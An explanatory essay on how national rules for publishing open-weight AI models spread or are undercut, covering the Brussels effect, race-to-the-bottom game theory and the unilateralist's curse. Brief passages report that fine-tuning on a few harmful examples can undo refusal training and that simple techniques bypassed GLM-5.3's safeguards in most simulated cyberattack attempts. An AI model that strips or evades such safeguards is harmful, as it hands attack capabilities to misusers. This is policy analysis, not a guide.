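# The Brussels effect and the race to the bottom in rules on open-weight AI release

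## Open-weight release and how one country's rules can spread

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, have been published by its developer for anyone to download. Governments disagree about whether developers of powerful models should be free to do this, and on what terms. Each country's rules affect other countries, because a model published in one is available in the others on the same day.

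Strict rules in one place have changed products everywhere before. In 2022 the European Union (EU) adopted a law requiring new phones to charge through a USB-C port by the end of 2024. Apple, which had long used its own connector, put USB-C on the iPhone 15 worldwide, including in countries with no such law. But Apple had to bring its phones into the EU to sell them there, and the EU could have blocked their sale. Once someone has posted a model file in California or Shanghai, a student in Paris can download it directly, without an importer or a shop. It is therefore unclear whether a strict rule on publishing models would spread as the charger rule did, or whether one permissive country would be enough to undo it.

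### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very large mathematical function. The code that defines its structure is fairly short, and nearly everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve its outputs. Training is also the main expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense.

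In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The software developer Simon Willison reported on his blog that the release contains 2.8 trillion numbers in files totalling 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model is harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that operating or retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, though plenty of smaller ones run on a personal computer. Many users will never download the files. When Willison wrote, seven companies were already selling access to Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

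Those seven companies sell hosted access, which means the customer sends requests through an app or a programming interface and the model stays on the provider's servers. A host can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, close an account, refuse a whole country, or withdraw the model. The developer of a model such as Anthropic's Claude keeps the weights to itself, so hosted access is the only kind available and the developer holds all of these controls. With Kimi K3, each host has these controls over its own customers, but no one has them over a person with a copy of the weights.

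The difference matters for law because a government can order a host to use its controls. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, the same order could have closed its own service but left every downloaded copy running.

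"Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight", though the two are often confused. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the open-source standard for software, has written a definition for AI that requires developers to supply the full training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Hardly any prominent model qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the required data information. Kimi K3 also fails the permission requirement. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone copy, alter and resell the model, but a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million in a year, including its affiliates, must first sign a separate agreement.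 Moonshot itself uses the term "open weight". The Chinese press normally uses "open source" more loosely, and People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) explains that an "open source" model mostly means one with open weights.

The label can change a developer's legal duties. Many rules don't distinguish between open-weight and proprietary models, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), but the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some requirements. However, access to the weights affects what people can do with a model more than the licence does, since the licence's owner can sue violators only if it can find them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used anyway.

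A developer also cannot take back a release. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded it and reposted it on other accounts, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet. Hosting sites can still take copies down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a real obstacle for casual users. Takedowns do little to stop a determined user, who needs only one surviving copy.

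The developer of an open-weight model also can't fix a flaw for all users at once, as a host can. It can only offer a new version and hope that people install it. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues add that the person who does this can post the altered model, so later users don't need the skill to alter it themselves.

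The important decisions therefore have to be made before the weights are published. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages for this reason. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened hosted access, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations. A developer can stop such a process at any point before the weights are released. A government that wants to prevent a release must also act before then, when it may have no authority over the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

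Open-weight models are widely downloaded and not far behind the best closed models. Mozilla estimates the lag at roughly four months, and China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide.

### Terms for how rules spread

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set rules partly to attract or keep firms, capital or talent that could go elsewhere. Delaware, for instance, keeps its company law attractive to American businesses and earns fees from those that register there. This competition can raise standards as well as lower them, since some firms will pay for reliable courts or for a safety certificate that buyers trust. In a race to the bottom, each government loosens its rules because others have or might. For example, one country cuts its tax on company profits, its neighbour cuts further to keep its factories, and the first country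 then cuts again.

The California effect is the opposite of a race to the bottom. A large market that regulates first and strictly leads other jurisdictions to tighten their own rules. The name comes from California's limits on car exhaust, which carmakers learned to meet and other American states then adopted. The Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012, is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market, without a treaty.

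Lawyers divide this spread into two kinds. In a de facto effect, firms choose to apply the strict market's rule in other markets, as Apple did with its charging port. In a de jure effect, other governments write the rule into their own law, as Brazil did in 2018 with a data protection statute that closely follows the EU's. Either can happen without the other. Apple changed its phones in countries that had passed no law on chargers, and a legislature can copy a foreign statute that local firms then ignore.

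### Whether rules converge, and whose rule decides

Arguments about a race to the bottom in AI tend to treat two separate questions as one: whether governments change their rules in response to one another, and whose rule decides the outcome when the rules differ.

Suppose that twenty countries each have a developer able to build a powerful model. Nineteen require independent testing before anyone publishes the weights, and the twentieth has no law on the subject. The developer there publishes an untested model, and by evening people in all twenty countries have copies. The most lenient country has determined what the world can download, without any race to the bottom. No government has loosened its rules, and the twentieth country's legislature may never have discussed AI, let alone tried to attract developers from abroad.

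Now suppose that a year earlier only five of the nineteen had the testing rule, and the other fourteen copied it from them. That would be a strong de jure effect, but the untested model would be just as available as before. Governments could also be weakening their rules to compete with one another while every developer still met the strictest standard, because each wanted customers in the market that imposed it. So even if many countries have copied the EU, EU law may not govern what developers publish. And showing that one permissive country is enough to defeat a ban does not show that governments are racing to weaken their rules.

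"The outcome" may mean whether anyone publishes the weights, what testing and documentation come with them, or who may lawfully build a business on them in a given country. The nineteen strict countries in the example cannot get the file back, but they can still fine a bank that uses it. One country's rule may therefore decide whether the model is public, while another's decides whether a hospital may install it.

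### Three views of whose rule decides

On the first view, a developer that wants customers everywhere will build to the strictest rule among the markets it needs to keep. This assumes that separate versions for separate markets would cost more than they gain, and that a few other conditions Bradford set out also hold. Published weights might seem to suit this argument well, since there is one file for the whole world.

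The second view draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If one copy of a model serves everyone, it needs only one lawful place to be posted, so the effective rule is the loosest among the places where somebody can build and publish a comparable model, even if the original developer does not move there. Özcan and colleagues observe that a model one company considers too dangerous to publish can come from another company after minimal evaluation, so a ban on the cautious developer may only change whose model people download.

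The third view is that the developer's home government makes the decision, meaning the government of the country where the developer is based and trains its models. Engineers, chips and data centres are hard to move quickly, and a government can put more pressure on a company within its borders than any foreign regulator can. A home government can also encourage release. The US government reportedly exempts American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026), and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) credits government support with a substantial part in the success of China's open models.

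The views differ first on money. A developer that gives its weights away has no sale for a foreign regulator to block, which favours the lenient jurisdiction. But most developers earn some money from related products and services. People's Daily lists cloud services, platforms for AI agents and paid fine-tuning (further training of a model for a particular job). Moonshot's licence protects this kind of income by requiring large hosts to negotiate. How much regulators in a strict market can demand therefore depends on how much of that income comes from customers there, and on whether the developer could lose those customers because of something it published elsewhere.

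The views also differ on how many countries can produce a model worth restricting. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that most of the capable open-weight models currently come from China. If only two or three countries can build at that level, the lenient jurisdiction will be home to one of the developers, and the second and third views will be hard to tell apart unless one home government tightens its rules and another does not. Under the second view, users would then switch to the remaining country's models and lose little. Under the third, the stricter rules would make a lasting difference, because the models are not perfect substitutes and the stricter government has kept its country's best ones out of circulation.

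The three views predict different outcomes if the EU were to require more testing before release. On the strict-market view, developers in Beijing and San Francisco would test more and publish the resulting model worldwide. On the lenient-jurisdiction view, at least one comparable model would appear without the tests, and Europeans would download it along with everyone else. On the home-government view, developers would wait for instructions from their own governments.

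## The case that the strictest large market sets the rule

In *Trading Up* (1995), a book on consumer and environmental rules, the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can make rules stricter. Critics of free trade have long warned of the opposite, a race to the bottom. As Bradford recounts Vogel's argument in *Exporting Standards* (2014), a manufacturer that wants to sell in California has to meet California's standards. Once it has paid to redesign its product, it often finds one production line cheaper than two, so it sells the redesigned product in other states as well. Because rivals that sell only at home don't bear the cost of meeting the rule, the manufacturer then has a reason to lobby its own government to impose it on them, and may do so even if it fought the rule abroad.

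Bradford (2012) applied this reasoning to the world economy in *The Brussels Effect*, and in 2020 she published a book on the subject, *The Brussels Effect: How the European Union Rules the World*. Earlier writers had mostly explained a country's influence by the size of its market. Market size alone could not explain why the EU set so many global standards while the United States, China and Japan, which also have very large markets, set so few. Bradford therefore added further conditions and put less weight on lobbying. In her view, firms often follow the EU's rule worldwide while their own governments keep a weaker one.

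Many firms would prefer a different rule, but they would lose more by giving up their European customers than by complying. Other governments can do little about this, which is the theory's sharpest difference from a race to the bottom. A government that finds an EU rule too strict gains nothing by loosening its own, because its exporters will keep following the EU's. It could displace the EU's rule only by passing an even stricter one.

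### Bradford's five conditions

The strict jurisdiction needs a large market, because a firm can always decline to sell there. The firm's decision depends on how much it would lose by leaving, compared with the cost of adapting its product. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles hardly affected them. Japanese and Korean carmakers had a strong presence in Europe, and Bradford reports that they adapted.

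A jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. Otherwise, firms can ignore the law and keep selling the old product. Bradford expected the fast-growing Asian economies to take time to acquire this capacity, however large their markets became.

The jurisdiction must also choose to be strict. A firm that meets the toughest standard usually meets the weaker ones too, so a large market with a middling standard has no influence over firms that already satisfy a tougher one. Until the 1980s the United States had the stricter consumer and environmental rules, and European firms adjusted to them. As the EU tightened its own rules, American firms began adjusting to those instead. When two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different point, a firm with a single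 product has to satisfy both, and the rest of the world gets a standard tougher than either government wrote. This fails if one regulator requires what another forbids, because no single product can satisfy both.

Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule applies to an "inelastic" target, one that cannot easily move out of its reach. Consumers are the main example. They rarely move abroad to buy a product that EU law forbids, so a toymaker, for instance, must comply or lose its EU customers. Capital moves far more easily. If the EU taxed financial trades heavily, traders could book them in another financial centre, and a shipowner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another country. Bradford accepts that mobile targets can set off a race to the bottom. Her theory therefore mainly covers rules on what firms may sell to consumers who are unlikely to move, which makes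 it narrower than its reputation suggests.

With these four conditions in place, the EU controls what firms sell in Europe. Its rule spreads only if firms also follow it where no law requires them to. They will do so when their product or conduct is non-divisible, meaning that separate versions for separate markets are impossible or cost more than they bring in. Many products and practices are divisible. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs to sell different editions at different prices. A company can give its European staff the holidays EU law requires and give its staff elsewhere fewer. In such cases, firms follow the strict rule only in Europe.

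### Why a firm might be unable to split its product

Sometimes a company cannot legally follow different rules in different markets. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US authorities had already cleared the deal. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the EU's refusal ended the merger everywhere. The relative size of the EU and US markets made no difference once the EU had the power to refuse.

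Technical non-divisibility arises when a firm cannot separate its operations by market. Bradford gives the example of Google, which had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe and so changed its practices worldwide. Such barriers can fall because, as she points out, firms have a reason to develop technology that separates their markets, which would let them follow weaker rules elsewhere.

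The non-divisibility in Vogel's account is economic. A firm could make two versions of its product, but it saves more by making one. Dow Chemical, for instance, announced that all its products would meet the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold them.

The reasons for following a single standard are often both technical and economic. If an American farmer grows EU-approved genetically modified crops for export and other varieties for the home market, pollen drifts between the fields, and the two harvests need separate machinery, storage and shipping containers. Some farmers have decided that the trouble and risk are too great and grow only EU-approved varieties.

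Economic non-divisibility can also disappear as production methods change. By 2014, Bradford listed even carmakers, the original case of the California effect, among firms that use different technologies to meet different emission standards.

### A worked example

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides the firm's decision into two parts: whether to stay in the strict market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too.

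A firm earns 30 in the strict market and 70 in the rest of the world. Complying with the strict rule costs 4. Keeping a second, laxer version for the other markets costs 3. If the firm sells the strict version everywhere instead, it forgoes 2, because some customers elsewhere dislike the higher price or the missing features. It has three options:

- One strict version for all markets yields 30 + 70 − 4 − 2 = 94.
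- Two versions yield 30 + 70 − 4 − 3 = 93.
- Leaving the strict market yields 70.

The firm sells the strict version everywhere because doing so forgoes 2 in other markets, while a second version would cost 3, a margin of only 1. The compliance cost doesn't affect this choice because the firm pays it either way. The firm stays in the strict market if its earnings there exceed the compliance cost plus the smaller of the other two costs. In this example, it earns 30 there, and those costs total 6.

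The table changes the numbers and marks the firm's best choice in bold.

| Change | One strict version | Two versions | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **94** | 93 | 70 |
| A second version costs 1 instead of 3 | 94 | **95** | 70 |
| The strict rule forgoes 5 elsewhere instead of 2 | 91 | **93** | 70 |
| Sales elsewhere double to 140, and the amount forgone doubles to 4 | 162 | **163** | 140 |
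| Compliance costs 35 instead of 4 | 63 | 62 | **70** |
| The strict market brings in 5 instead of 30 | 69 | 68 | **70** |

A large strict market keeps the firm from leaving, but its size alone does not make the firm apply the rule elsewhere. The firm would stay even if the strict market shrank from 30 to 7. If the markets outside it double in size, the firm gives up twice as much by selling the strict version there, while the cost of developing a second version may hardly change. This is why Siegmann and Anderljung look at the EU's share of the world market as well as its absolute size.

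The firm could also break the law by selling the lax version everywhere. That would yield 100 minus its expected losses from fines and exclusion. If those losses are less than 6, breaking the law is the most profitable option, so a strict rule will not spread without enforcement.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung's report is the fullest application of this theory to AI. They published it in August 2022, about two years before the EU's AI Act came into force, and based their forecasts on the European Commission's draft of April 2021. At the time, Siegmann was an economics fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

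Siegmann and Anderljung started from Bradford's conditions and added one about industry structure. A rule can spread through firms only if the same firms sell both inside and outside the EU. The EU's chemicals law, for example, spread through multinational chemical companies, while its rules on metals did not spread because most metal producers sell only in their own region. Siegmann and Anderljung went through the draft Act category by category and judged how well each type of AI system and each duty met the conditions. They also compared the draft with earlier EU laws on data protection, product liability and product safety.

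Most of the draft's duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a medical device. The Commission expected these to make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market. It estimated that the duties would add 6 to 10 per cent to the investment needed to develop such a system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 per cent. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU made up at least 15 per cent of the world AI market. On these numbers, most large firms would have little reason to leave the EU market, but it was less clear whether they would make a separate version for it.

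Whether a company follows a strict market's rule everywhere or makes a separate version for that market depends largely on how early in development the two versions would have to split, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late "forking". Tesla once met European rules on driver assistance with a software update that limited Autopilot there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can just as easily show only Europeans a notice that they are talking to a chatbot. But if a rule concerns training data, a second version may require training a second model. The company would then pay twice for data collection and computing, and lose much of the saving from using one system everywhere.

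Their main forecasts of de facto spread were these:

| Part of the 2021 draft | Would firms apply it outside the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Likely, where the duties are new | Makers of medical devices usually design one product for the world |
| Foundation models | Likely for some | A second model is expensive to train |
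| Software for hiring, firing and assigning work | Plausible | Buyers may treat EU compliance as a sign of quality |
| Biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Buyers want reassurance about controversial uses |
| Credit scoring, policing, border control, utilities | Unlikely | Markets are national or regional |
| Notices that content or a conversation comes from AI | Likely for some, but weakly | A notice is easy to show only in the EU |
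| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Firms can simply withdraw the product from the EU |

Among the duties for high-risk systems, they thought those on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity had a reasonable chance of spreading. Once a firm has written the documentation or fixed a weakness, other customers can benefit at little extra cost. Human oversight is different because a firm with more customers may need more staff to provide it. The rules on training data could favour a single version by forcing changes early in development. But if they required data that reflected European conditions, firms would need a separate European model, and the effect would disappear.

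They called their conclusions tentative and their review of the individual duties cursory. They gave verdicts such as "likely" and "perhaps" without attaching probabilities, so the table shows which parts of the draft they thought most likely to spread, but not how likely any of them was. They listed hiring software among the most likely cases but said elsewhere that they were unsure about it.

They also expected some governments to copy parts of the Act, especially the duties for high-risk systems, and thought China was more likely to do so than the US federal government. They were less confident about the lobbying step in Vogel's mechanism. It had often worked for Californian and other American rules, but they found only one clearly reported case that began with an EU rule, an environmental management scheme that an international standard later copied.

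### What they said about models

Foundation models are large models that other companies adapt to many uses, much like what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for them, and the EU's member states were still discussing whether to add some. A text from November 2021 would have treated such a model as high-risk only if its provider intended it for high-risk uses. Another, from May 2022, would have imposed some of the high-risk duties on any general model that others might put to high-risk uses. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a rule like the May 2022 one could plausibly spread through the large companies that offered these models.

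They also described how it might spread without such a rule. Suppose a European company builds a hiring tool on someone else's model and has to document how that model was trained. It will want the information from the model's developer, and may pay more for a model that comes with it. The developer then has a commercial reason to comply even if the law doesn't directly require it to. A developer could also comply to protect its reputation or to sell a high-risk product of its own.

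Two things could weaken the effect. A developer might forbid high-risk uses in its terms, as OpenAI did when it barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who gets credit or a job. Developers might also be able to meet the rules by fine-tuning a finished model or filtering its outputs, which would make a separate European version cheap. Siegmann and Anderljung left the second possibility as an open empirical question. They cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, a small fraction of what a leading model costs now, so a rule that required a second training run would now give developers a far stronger reason to keep to one version.

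Their analysis of how AI rules would spread does not address open-source release. It mostly deals with companies that sell a product or provide access to a model, and so can tell where their customers are. It also predates the worldwide popularity of Chinese open-weight models. They thought a de facto effect was less likely to reach China because its dominant technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and those that did usually already had separate products for foreign markets. A Chinese developer that publishes one set of weights for everyone does not fit that description.

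### The argument for published weights

A company that offers hosted access can give Europeans a separate version, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected checking users' locations to be cheap. A developer that publishes weights can't separate users this way. If it posts a strict file and a lax one, people in Europe can download either, and so can the companies that build products for them. If EU law treats the lax file as a model supplied in Europe, the developer gains nothing by also offering the strict one, so a developer that needs the European market must publish only weights that comply with EU rules.

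On this argument, published weights are about as non-divisible as a product can be, because a developer cannot publish a file to everyone except Europeans. A release is more like the General Electric merger, which could not have gone ahead in America alone, than the iPhone's charging port. Apple could have kept its old connector for America but chose not to.

In the worked example, the firm can no longer offer two versions and has to choose between 94 and 70. This matters most when the strict rule is unpopular elsewhere. If the firm can maintain a second version for 3, it will stop selling the strict version worldwide once selling it everywhere loses more than 3 in other markets. Without a second version, it will accept losses of almost 26 before it leaves the strict market, because it earns 30 there and pays 4 to comply. A rule too costly to spread through ordinary products could therefore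 spread through published weights.

Siegmann and Anderljung's account of early forking supports this argument, though they do not make it themselves. A developer has to settle the training data before it trains the model and carry out any required safety tests before it posts the file. Few developers would pay to train a leading model twice. They can also reuse the paperwork across markets, because a test report or a description of the training data is as accurate in Brazil as in Belgium. The European company with the hiring tool needs the same information whether it rents a model or downloads one, so developers who want their weights widely used in Europe have a reason to supply it.

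This argument assumes that the law applies to a file posted abroad and that the developer has European income to lose. A developer with no such income is like the American carmakers that sold almost no cars in Europe, and under Bradford's theory it has no reason to comply.

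## The case that the most lenient jurisdiction decides

A country has little power over a developer that works elsewhere and earns almost nothing from customers in that country. This supports two separate arguments that the loosest rule prevails. The competition argument is that governments loosen their rules to keep developers from leaving. The minimum-rule argument is that one permissive country with a capable developer is enough, even if no government changes its rules.

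### Why governments might loosen their rules

Competition between governments can do good. The classic case for it is Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), in which households choose among many towns, each with its own taxes and services. Parents might pay more to live near good schools, while a retired couple might prefer a cheaper town without them. A town that taxes heavily and spends badly loses residents. Over time people settle in towns that suit them, and each town provides roughly what its residents are willing to pay for.

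Tiebout's result depends on strong assumptions. Households must be able to move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. One town's services must not affect people in another. The household that moves also pays the taxes and uses the schools, so its choice shows how much it values the services given what they cost.

When a country requires months of testing before release, an AI developer based there bears the cost, while the tests mostly protect other people. If the developer moves to another country, its departure shows that the rule was expensive, but not whether the rule was worth having. The harm from a bad release also crosses borders. Suppose a release does 100 units of damage worldwide and brings its home country 5 units of benefit in jobs and taxes. If that country suffers 2 per cent of the damage, it comes out 3 units ahead and has a reason to permit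 the release, even though the world as a whole loses 95.

That government would be too lenient even if no developer could move. If developers can move, it has another reason to loosen its rules. Economists often describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two countries each have developers that will move to whichever country has the looser rule. A country that attracts the other's developers gains 3, and the other loses 3. If either country permits a dangerous release, both suffer a harm of 2, because the weights reach both. A second, similar release adds no harm.

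| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −5, B gets 1 |
| **A loosens** | A gets 1, B gets −5 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If B stays strict, A gets 1 by loosening and 0 by staying strict. If B loosens, A gets −2 by loosening too and −5 by staying strict. A therefore does better by loosening whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both loosen and each gets −2, when each would have got 0 if both had stayed strict.

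This result depends on developers being willing to move. If they aren't, the 3 disappears from the table, and a country that loosens first only harms itself. The result also depends on how much of the harm each country suffers at home. If the harm were 4 instead of 2, the first country to loosen would end up with −1, so it would rather stay strict as long as it trusted the other to do the same. It would still loosen if the other did, because if it stayed strict it would suffer the harm anyway and lose its developers too. The two governments would then only need to reassure each other that they will stay strict. Unlike the prisoners in the original story, governments can also sign agreements and retaliate against a country that breaks them.

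### Companies that play governments off against each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, apply a similar analysis to AI but give companies a more active role. In their model, a government starts by regulating what happens within its borders. A company can then comply, withdraw, or move the regulated activity to a country with looser rules while still serving its original customers. They call this last option evasion. The government can tolerate evasion or extend its law to activities abroad.

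Companies can easily evade a jurisdiction's rules on digital products by doing the regulated work elsewhere. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence. Europeans could use the service, but Google avoided liability under EU copyright law because it had done the copying outside the EU. Companies can also reward a lenient government with jobs and exports, as technology companies did in Ireland, and other governments may then match its terms. Still, Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond by extending their laws.

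They describe four possible international outcomes, which depend on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere:

- **Multiple local regimes:** Each country keeps its own rule and tolerates some evasion, and companies adapt at little cost. Consumer protection mostly works this way.
- **International harmonisation:** Governments agree on common rules because their differences have become too expensive.
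- **Unilateral imposition:** Companies follow one strict country's rule everywhere, which is the Brussels effect.
- **Fragmentation:** Governments insist on their own rules even if products get worse or companies leave.

For AI, they expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation between allies, because governments consider the technology too important to leave to foreign rules. They don't predict a race to the bottom, but they warn that companies could start one, and they see the campaigns against privacy and AI safety laws as an early sign. One of their examples is a 2024 California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed after technology companies argued that it would hurt the state in the innovation race.

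A veto after lobbying is weak evidence for the competition argument, because the governor may have decided that the bill was bad. The veto supports the argument only if the governor feared that developers would leave or fall behind foreign competitors.

### One permissive country is enough

Suppose each country's rule has a strictness score, from 0 for no restrictions to 10 for a complete ban. A company that sells an indivisible product must meet the highest score among the markets it can't afford to lose. For published weights, the effective rule is the lowest score:

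effective rule = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Here s₁ is the score of the first country, s₂ that of the second, and so on. The list should include only countries with a developer able to build the model and willing to publish it, so a country with no AI law and no AI industry doesn't affect the result.

If four countries have strictness scores of 9, 6, 4 and 0, and the country at 0 has no capable developer, the effective rule is 4. Raising the strictest country's score from 9 to 10 changes nothing. If the country at 4 tightens its rule to 8, the effective rule rises only to 6, because developers in the country at 6 can still publish. If a capable developer appears in the country at 0, the effective rule falls to 0 without any legislature voting on it.

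Which countries' rules matter depends partly on how capable the model is. If only one country can build the most capable models, its rule alone determines whether their weights become public, until developers elsewhere catch up. A strict rule there could delay the spread of a capability even if it couldn't prevent it.

A single score for leniency is a simplification. One country might require security tests but no information about training data, and another might require the reverse. Neither country is more lenient overall, and one model could be released to the world without the tests and another without the information.

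### The unilateralist's curse

The minimum rule would matter less if the most lenient government were usually right. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a reason to doubt this. They consider actions that affect everybody and that any one of several parties can take alone. Each party honestly tries to judge whether the action would do more good than harm, and each makes mistakes. The party with the most favourable estimate will be the one that acts, and that estimate is likely to be too favourable.

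In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The bias towards action comes entirely from letting the most optimistic party decide, since nobody in the model is selfish or has judgement that leans towards action.

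If a release is harmful and each of N governments independently has a probability p of wrongly permitting it, the chance that at least one permits it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If five governments each have a 20 per cent chance of permitting it, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, which leaves a 67 per cent chance that at least one permits it. With ten such governments, that chance rises to 89 per cent.

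If a release would do more good than harm, it helps that the most lenient jurisdiction decides, because one overcautious government can't stop it. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which any one party can block an action and the most pessimistic party decides. The EU's veto of the General Electric merger is an example. If a strict market could stop weights from being released anywhere, the world would probably lose some worthwhile releases.

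They propose that the parties share information, demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or accept a group decision such as a majority vote. In one version of their model, if four parties could act, each should do so only when its estimate of the benefit exceeds the typical error in such estimates. Obeying national law would solve the problem among developers in one country but recreate it between countries, since the government with the most favourable view of the action would be the most likely to permit it.

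### How many governments really decide

The 67 per cent figure assumes that governments decide independently, which is doubtful because they see much of the same evidence. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test advanced models, examined Kimi K3 together and published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), days before the model's weights were due to be released. Governments also respond to the same events. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that same month that the United States and China were both considering limits on open-weight models.

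When governments rely on the same evidence, it is less likely that at least one of them will permit release. Suppose tests of a model are equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. Each of the five governments has a 5 per cent chance of permitting release after alarming tests and a 35 per cent chance after reassuring ones. Each government's average chance is still 20 per cent, but the chance that at least one permits release falls from 67 to about 56 per cent.

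Governments can also influence each other in the opposite direction. One might permit a release because the others have refused it, hoping to attract their developers. If exactly one of five governments permitted each release, but not always the same one, each could still refuse four times out of five, yet the chance of a release would be 100 per cent.

Fewer than five jurisdictions may matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Chinese and that the leading American one was about three months behind it. If only China and the United States matter, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of permitting release, the chance that at least one permits it is 36 per cent.

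A developer may also decline to publish what the law allows. If each developer with permission went ahead only half the time, the chance of a release from at least one of five independent countries would fall from 67 to 41 per cent. Anthropic, for example, initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted security teams because the model could build complete software exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. Z.ai, by contrast, released GLM-5.3 in stages and had made the weights public by September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits too, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and say that Anthropic's limited release had gained defenders about five months.

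### How far behind open-weight models are

The time a strict rule on the leading developers could gain depends on how soon others publish a comparable model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

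AISI's researchers didn't adjust the open-weight models to get the best results from them, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Their simulated networks had no active defenders, which made them easier to attack than well-protected real ones. The researchers also warned that the estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jump closed models made in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

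Kimi K3, released shortly afterwards, did not match it. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well short of the best American models at 28.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI.

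Estimates of general ability mostly show a smaller gap. Epoch AI calculated the average gap for the leading open-weight models released from January to May 2026. Raschka instead measured the time from the release of the first public closed model with the same score to the day each open model's weights became public.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
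| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
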